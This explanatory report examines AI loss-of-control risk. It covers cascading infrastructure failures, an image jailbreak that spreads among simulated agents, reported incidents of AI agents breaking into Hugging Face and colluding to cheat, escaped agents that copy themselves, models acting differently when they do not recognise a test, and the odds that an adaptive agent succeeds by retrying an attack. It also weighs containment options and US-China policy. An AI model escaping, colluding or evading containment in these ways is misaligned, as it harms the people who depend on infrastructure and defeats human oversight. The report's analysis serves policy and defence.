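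The main concern is that AI can create links that ordinary infrastructure maps don't show. Two power companies with separate grids may use the same AI model, so one bad update could affect both. AI systems that protect equipment might also react to each other and make a disturbance worse. A failure that spreads through software may leave much less time to respond than one that spreads through cables and pumps.

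In one example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults technical manuals. An attacker alters a manual, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks sensible but is unsafe. An engineer under time pressure accepts it. The switch strains neighbouring equipment, and other software reuses the false information, which makes the fault harder to diagnose.

Each step in this example is plausible, although Thapa and colleagues do not present it as a real event. The attackers they describe are people, such as criminals, insiders and government hackers, but an escaped AI agent could also alter a manual. The researchers recommend measuring the total time from the start of a failure to its containment. A tool that detects a fault in one second doesn't help much if staff need an hour to agree on what to do.

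### Failures among interacting agents

Programs can fail together even when each does what its owner intended. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, and the book was eventually listed at more than $23 million. Nobody bought it at that price, and the mistake was easy to correct once a person noticed. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash also reacted to one another, with far more money at stake.

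AI agents can exchange instructions as well as prices, so one agent's bad behaviour could spread to others. In 2024 Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and shared images. They gave one agent an image altered to make agents ignore their safety training and pass the image on. Almost all the agents were infected within a few dozen rounds. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, it reaches a million in 20 rounds.

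All of Gu's agents ran on the same model, which made them unusually easy to infect, and they had no monitoring to remove the image. The simulation is therefore a warning about large groups of identical agents rather than an estimate of what would happen among agents from different companies.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but interfere with each other, much as Amazon's two programs did. In conflict, they want different outcomes, and in collusion, they cooperate against people's interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closest to collusion, because they helped one another cheat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies groups of agents that outgrow human oversight as an accidental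 form of loss of control. Perhaps no single company could stop the whole of such a group.

### Which links between the domains have evidence

Some links between the five domains have caused harm many times, while others exist only in arguments.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Information to finance | Online warnings sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank | Documented |
| Information to biology | In a 2021 experiment, false claims cut firm intentions to have a COVID-19 vaccine by about 6 percentage points | Documented for intentions |
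| Biology to finance and society | COVID-19 closed schools and courts, and American shares fell 34% in five weeks | Documented |
| Finance to society | Far-right parties have tended to gain votes after financial crises | Documented, over years |
| Information to nuclear command | False warnings have reached officers, but none has led to a launch | Near misses only |
| Finance or society to nuclear command | Unrest might make a government more likely to misread a warning | Argued for |
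| Any other domain to the release of a pathogen | A laboratory in a country in crisis might neglect its safety checks | Argued for |

Power and computing connect most of the domains too. NotPetya disrupted hospitals and Merck's vaccine production, and the blackout stopped card payments. These cases show that a technical failure can make it harder to treat the sick, but not that it can cause a pandemic.

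The damage usually weakens as it spreads. If a shop can't take cards for a day, it loses some sales, but its bank is hardly affected. COVID-19 was an exception because it did serious harm in several domains for years, and a nuclear war would be another.

AI systems have already shown that they can break into computers, but outages caused by computer failures have usually been short. A pandemic or a nuclear war would do lasting harm almost everywhere, but either would be much harder for an AI system to cause. Both points weaken the claim that one loss of control would reach every domain. The claim is most convincing for a long failure of power or computing, which would harm all five domains even if the damage did not spread between them.

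### What an adversary that adapts would change

An AI agent could damage a bank and a power company that had no software in common, because it could try to find a way into each and rewrite its code for different systems. The NotPetya malware did not search for ways into companies without links to Ukraine, and the faulty CrowdStrike update could not rewrite itself to crash Macs. An agent might also wait for a storm or a market panic, when defenders would already be busy.

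An agent could also try again after a failure. Suppose it gets ten attempts at each step in the chain that has a 0.003 chance of success. If each attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first, the agent completes the chain about 56 percent of the time. If defenders shut it out after two attempts at any step, it succeeds only about 2.6 percent of the time. These figures overstate the agent's chances, because a defence that stops its first attempt would probably stop many of the later ones. The agent also couldn't simply repeat a national crisis until a government misread a warning. The figures still show why quick detection, which limits retries, matters much more against an agent than against a storm.

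Human attackers adapt too, and their record is somewhat reassuring. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also wiped the power companies' computers and flooded a call centre so that customers couldn't report the outage. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply within about six hours, avoiding a longer crisis because they could still operate the switches by hand. But a large group of AI agents could attack many more companies at once, and there might not be enough engineers to reach every substation.

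An AI system needs electricity and working networks, so if it damaged infrastructure and caused a long blackout, it could shut down the computers it runs on. A system that tries to keep itself running would therefore have a reason to avoid the worst cascades, but it could still cause a blackout by mistake.

### What containing a loss of control would take

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalating an incident, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels could provide that threshold if governments decided in advance what to do at each level. China at least recognises the problem in its national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures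 for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how American officials might respond to a loss of control over AI. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

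The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this problem is realistic, because the company disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.

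Participants also wanted to switch off the most dangerous systems without shutting everything down, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could do it. They asked for backup systems for food, health care and finance, and for a way to communicate that the agents couldn't have compromised. Some steps, such as isolating data centres that might be infected, made sense whoever was to blame.

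The exercises are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting events. RAND's scenario assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. But several of the gaps in planning would matter in a much smaller incident. For example, a government would need to know how to disconnect one water company's pumps from the internet even if the attacker were an amateur hacker.

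If an AI agent had spread worldwide and threatened humanity, the options for stopping it would be very poor. Vermeer (2025) examines three in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings might still protect many of the computers. Other nuclear powers might also think a war had begun and retaliate.

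Shutting down the internet would be difficult because data can take many alternative routes, and it would cut off services that people need. The remaining option is a specialised AI system that hunts the rogue one, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The pulse and the shutdown would also harm many domains at once, and could cause much of the damage that people feared from the AI system.

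He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. These would probably be much more useful in the early stages, but they work only while people know where the system is running. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI system controls many resources before anyone notices.

Much of the useful work therefore has to happen before an incident. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and argues that the impossible cases require investing in resilience immediately to limit what an AI system could attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life, which makes resilience worth paying for even if none is catastrophic.

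Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, which the blackout had barely affected. If an attack hit many countries at once, their neighbours might have no electricity to spare. Each country would then need enough power stations that can start without outside electricity, and crews who have practised starting them without the usual computers.

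## Do rival states share the danger, and can they act on it?

France and Morocco could send Spain electricity without strengthening a rival. But if AI agents escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, the two countries with the most expertise to contain them would be the United States and China, which are competing to build the most capable AI. Each would suffer if the other lost control of its AI, but both governments would have to believe this and trust each other enough to act on it.

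There are three main views about what rival states should do. Some researchers and governments want joint rules. The Trump administration thinks staying ahead of China is the best protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect mutual threats of sabotage to restrain both the United States and China.

### The case for joint rules

An escaped AI system could cross borders, so each country's safety depends partly on how careful its rival is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point to argue against Americans who want to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a state that expected to lose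 might start a war and the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also think a race would undermine liberal democracy.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This means each prefers to keep an agreement as long as it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by breaking it whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to ask whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

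### A race between two states

Suppose that two states must each decide whether to race or hold back. The winner of a race gains 10, a state left behind loses 30, and a loss of control costs both of them 1,000. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Each state that races has a probability *p* of losing control, independently of the other. (All these values are invented.) The average result for a state is

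both hold back: 0

it races alone: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p

it holds back alone: −30(1 − p) − 1,000p

both race: −10(1 − p)² − 1,000(1 − (1 − p)²)

The −10 in the last line is the average of the values for winning and being left behind, and (1 − p)² is the chance that neither state loses control.

| Value of *p* | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
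| 0.5% | 0 | 5.0 | −34.9 | −19.9 |
| 1.5% | 0 | −5.2 | −44.6 | −39.5 |
| 3% | 0 | −20.3 | −59.1 | −68.5 |

At 0.5 percent, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up at −19.9, although both would get 0 if they both held back. Inspections alone wouldn't help, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would still gain 5 by racing. An agreement would need a penalty for racing larger than 5.

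At 1.5 percent, a state does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do so too. At 1.1 percent, it would need to be 89 percent sure. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and inspections could be very useful because they could raise that confidence.

At 3 percent, a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. Even if the rival is already racing, joining in would only make things worse by adding a second possible source of catastrophe.

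The best choice changes when *p* is about 1 percent and again at about 2 percent. If the harm from a loss of control were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the changes would come at about 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The choice therefore depends on what a government believes *p* to be, relative to the stakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics and the worried group disagreed enough that two governments with their views would be on opposite sides of both thresholds.

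If one government thinks *p* is 0.5 percent and the other thinks it is 3 percent, the first will race and the second will hold back. The second then faces an average loss of 59 by its own estimate, which gives it a strong reason to stop its rival by other means.

Real governments have more choices than this. They can race more or less carefully, which changes *p*, and they can respond later to what a rival does. But a government that doubts the danger will probably still see little reason to accept limits, however much it would suffer if it were wrong.

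### Staying ahead as the best defence

On 13 September 2026, Donald Trump rejected calls from AI companies to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that negative forces were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

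This argument has some force. A country with the best models can look for flaws in its own software before attackers do, and a comfortable lead gives its companies time for testing. The game also supports the argument, up to a point. If everyone knows that the United States would win any race, then at a risk of 1.5 percent China has nothing to gain by racing. The United States, knowing this, does better by holding back too, so a secure lead would remove the need for trust.

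But the US lead may not be secure. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of cyber ability, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from the model's training. This is only one test, and Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". Still, if China thinks it can catch up, it has a reason to keep racing.

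A lead in AI also protects a country much more from its rival's models than from its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Better American models might help contain such agents, but they might also escape themselves. The leading country would probably be the first to build a system capable of causing a severe loss of control.

It is also unclear whether safety measures would make the United States lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is too small to matter, and that they might even help. For example, better security at AI companies makes it harder for AI agents to escape and for Chinese spies to get in. This is a good reply to people who oppose testing and security rules on competitive grounds, but it would be much less convincing as a defence of a long pause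 that only one country observed.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American attempt to win the race to superintelligence. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. An attempt to win would alarm China because the Americans could use a superintelligence to dominate the country, or lose control of one that could destroy it.

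They therefore expect each country to sabotage any AI project that threatens it, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a company's staff, then secretly interfere with training or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power stations, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. The last resort would be a wider conflict.

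Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists because data centres are hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as on the surface, and spies could still get in. To keep the deterrent stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to which actions. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

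In the game, a threat of sabotage could work even at a risk of 0.5 percent. A state that races alone gains 5 on average, so it would hold back if it expected to lose more than that from sabotage. Deterrence has an advantage over a promise because it doesn't require either state to trust the other or to fear losing control.

But the threat works only if both sides can tell when a project has gone too far. A training run that produces a dangerous system may look like any other, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. A country could therefore attack too late, or destroy a harmless project. It would also have to strike first, in peacetime, while a nuclear power can wait to be attacked and then retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Attacks on data centres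 could plausibly add to that risk.

Secret sabotage could even cause a loss of control. If intruders corrupt a model's training data without being noticed, the developer may release a model whose behaviour it understands less well than it thinks. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents. OpenAI didn't decide to let its agents attack Hugging Face, so a threat of retaliation could have prevented the attack only by making the company more careful. Once agents have copied themselves elsewhere, destroying the original data centre doesn't stop them.

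There is also little public sign that MAIM works as described. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fully automated AI research the most dangerous kind of project and think a loss of control would probably result. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu openly says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", yet neither government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage such work by the other. They may be making such threats in private, or they may not yet think the danger is great enough. Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, now leads AI at Meta, so his own project could become a target.

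### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest agreement so far concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The two leaders stated a principle but did not define human control or set out a way to verify it.

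Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026. Afterwards both sides said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). China's account also said that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*). Trump described the talks less warmly, saying that China wanted to stop American progress because it was far behind, and that the side in the lead shouldn't merge its efforts with a rival's (Antena 3, *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*).

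In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

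Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China objected, but the leaders still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on China's official news agency, quotes Xi as calling for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

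Bessent is the source for the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted on 20 November that the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

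Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He referred to "any military decisions", but also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The difference matters because guns on American warships can already track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. A rule about every decision would prohibit this, while a rule about major actions probably wouldn't. Without a text, it is unclear which rule the two leaders accepted, or whether both thought they were accepting one.

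According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations", but he also repeated that the winner of the race would win everything. On 1 December, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial research academy. He called for countries to cooperate on risk assessment, technical standards, safety testing and emergency response, while protecting their national security and development. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

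The two governments have a principle on nuclear weapons and a plan for an incident channel and a dialogue. One official has also described a wider military understanding. This is more than they had in 2023, but none of it limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

### Whether the two governments believe in the danger

The American government's position is mixed. VOA reports that at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that people had to watch it and be careful. These remarks suggest he thinks *p* is low but not zero.

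China's official statements express more concern. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations, possibly threatening human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on China's AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article didn't call for slowing down.

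Chinese outlets also use the danger as an argument against the United States. A July commentary on Qiushi's website, *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that American policy paid too little attention to safety. "Human control" may also mean something narrower in Beijing than elsewhere. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's race to develop AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A government that fears that AI might weaken its rule could support strict limits on chatbots without thinking that AI threatens humanity.

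A country that is behind has a reason to propose restraint whether or not it believes in the danger, because a joint slowdown would give it time to catch up. Trump's suspicion of China is therefore reasonable, but China may still be sincere, since a country that feared a catastrophe would make the same proposal. Sacrifices would be better evidence. China could, for example, slow one of its own leading laboratories or let foreign inspectors into a data centre, but it has shown little sign of doing either. On 30 November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed an American article that predicted China would panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies.

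The United States has also given up little to show that it takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Its chip restrictions cost American companies sales, but they are meant to slow China down and would make sense even if that risk didn't exist.

### The United Nations and states without frontier models

The UN Security Council has discussed AI several times without agreeing on what to do. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments, while Russia's representative doubted whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. The American position was much the same a year later, when Bengio,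 Amodei and Altman gave their warnings. The United States, China and Russia can each veto the Council's decisions, so it can adopt a binding rule only if none of them blocks it.

The UN General Assembly can act without them, although it can't legally bind them. In August 2025 it created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all UN members and the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs. Both deal only with civilian AI, so neither covers nuclear command or the military understanding that Bessent described. The panel can't inspect laboratories, but it can give governments a common account of the evidence, which could narrow their disagreement about *p*.

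Most states have no frontier models and little say over the states that do. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted seven major international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Yet these countries share the danger. If a third state in the game loses 1,000 whenever either racer loses control, and each racer has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the third state loses about 10 on average and has no chance of winning anything.

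Smaller states also have more immediate concerns. India's agency learned from the companies that foreign agents had entered Indian systems, and Australia waited roughly three months to hear from OpenAI. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped India or Australia. Governments without frontier models also worry that safety rules could lock in the leaders' advantage, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty divided the world into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. They are more likely to support strict rules that come with access to computing power and help with defence.

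Some smaller states have influence. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Any serious system for tracking the chips would need cooperation from both the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### What one state can check about another

Verification, or checking that another state is keeping an agreement, is most feasible for large physical things. A frontier data centre needs so much power and cooling that satellites can usually find it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a licence for each sale of advanced chips, cameras that reveal tampering, and inspections to confirm that the chips are in their recorded locations.

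Chips could also help to prove their location. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues think that, with several trusted computers, the method could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is often enough to identify the country.

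This would work best for chips that American companies design. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence, because it is trying to develop its own. American sales records and software wouldn't cover Chinese chips, so China would have to agree to a similar system.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for, because the same data centre can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, without revealing any secrets. They call this idea speculative. Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector or hidden anything from it.

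Two countries could already run the same safety tests and compare the results. Such tests show how a particular model behaved in a particular setup, but they can't rule out that a country has a better model in secret, or that the tested model will behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test. OpenAI's agents were far more likely to break into infrastructure in the test setup than under ChatGPT's safeguards, so the countries would have to agree on the setup as well as the questions.

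Other things are almost impossible to check from outside. A finished model is a file that somebody can copy, and a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. The military understanding from Shenzhen is especially hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council has called for clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, according to VOA.

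### Lessons from nuclear weapons, aviation and disease

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can cooperate and tend to start with communication. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained event that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They first limited their missiles in 1972, when satellites could count the silos. They did not agree to detailed inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

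An AI incident channel resembles the first two agreements, which needed hardly any verification. This history will be harder to apply to limits on AI, because missiles are large and slow to build, while a trained model is small and quick to copy. Private companies also build most frontier models, whereas Moscow and Washington owned the weapons they were negotiating about.

Aviation is a better model for learning from accidents. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft can take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash rather than assign blame. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators helped recover data from its recorders. But three years later China still hadn't published a final report, and its aviation regulator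 said that releasing the information could endanger national security. A state is much more likely to withhold findings about an accident involving a secret AI model than about one involving a passenger plane.

Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas an organisation may never notice that an AI agent has been in its systems. AI incidents are more like outbreaks of disease, which can spread before anyone reports them. The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Countries have often been reluctant to report outbreaks, partly because doing so can harm them. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region.

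AI companies and governments face similar pressures not to disclose incidents. OpenAI's disclosures led California to sue it, and Qiushi's website used the Hugging Face attack to criticise American policy. Companies should still be held responsible for negligence, but a reporting system works better if the penalty for hiding an incident is much larger than the penalty for reporting one.

### Steps that need little trust

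Each step needs about as much trust as a state would lose if its rival cheated.

| Step | Loss if the other side cheats | What a state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Small: it knows no less than before | Traces on its own networks |
| Sharing test methods | Small, if the tests don't explain how to do harm | Whether the tests work on its own models |
| Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches | Small: keeping its own promise still protects it | Very little |
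| Declaring large data centres and chips | Moderate: it may reveal targets | Location and size, but not use |
| Limiting how capable models may become | Large: it could fall far behind | Some of the computing power, few of the methods |

The American and Chinese governments have so far kept to the steps in the first three rows. This makes sense for two rivals that disagree about the danger, because these steps are worth taking even if *p* is only 0.5 percent. They also do the least to slow a race, and a warning that agents have escaped is useful only after the escape.

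Participants in RAND's exercises at first had to guess whether an attack came from escaped AI agents or from a rival. An incident channel could prevent a war by showing that escaped agents were responsible. But a message from Beijing would help only if Washington believed it, and a government might order an attack and then falsely claim that its AI agents had escaped.

The message would therefore need details the other side could check, such as the network addresses the agents had used and the passwords they had stolen. An offer to shut down the computers involved would be even more convincing. None of this would require either country to hand over a model or reveal how it was trained.

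The channel would also be only as fast as the companies that supply it with information. OpenAI took twelve days to realise what its agents were doing in July, and until then a hotline would have had nothing to transmit. Each government could fix part of this on its own by requiring companies to report escaped agents within a day of discovering them, and by practising with false alarms. The two governments could then agree on a message format and a list of people who would answer at any hour.
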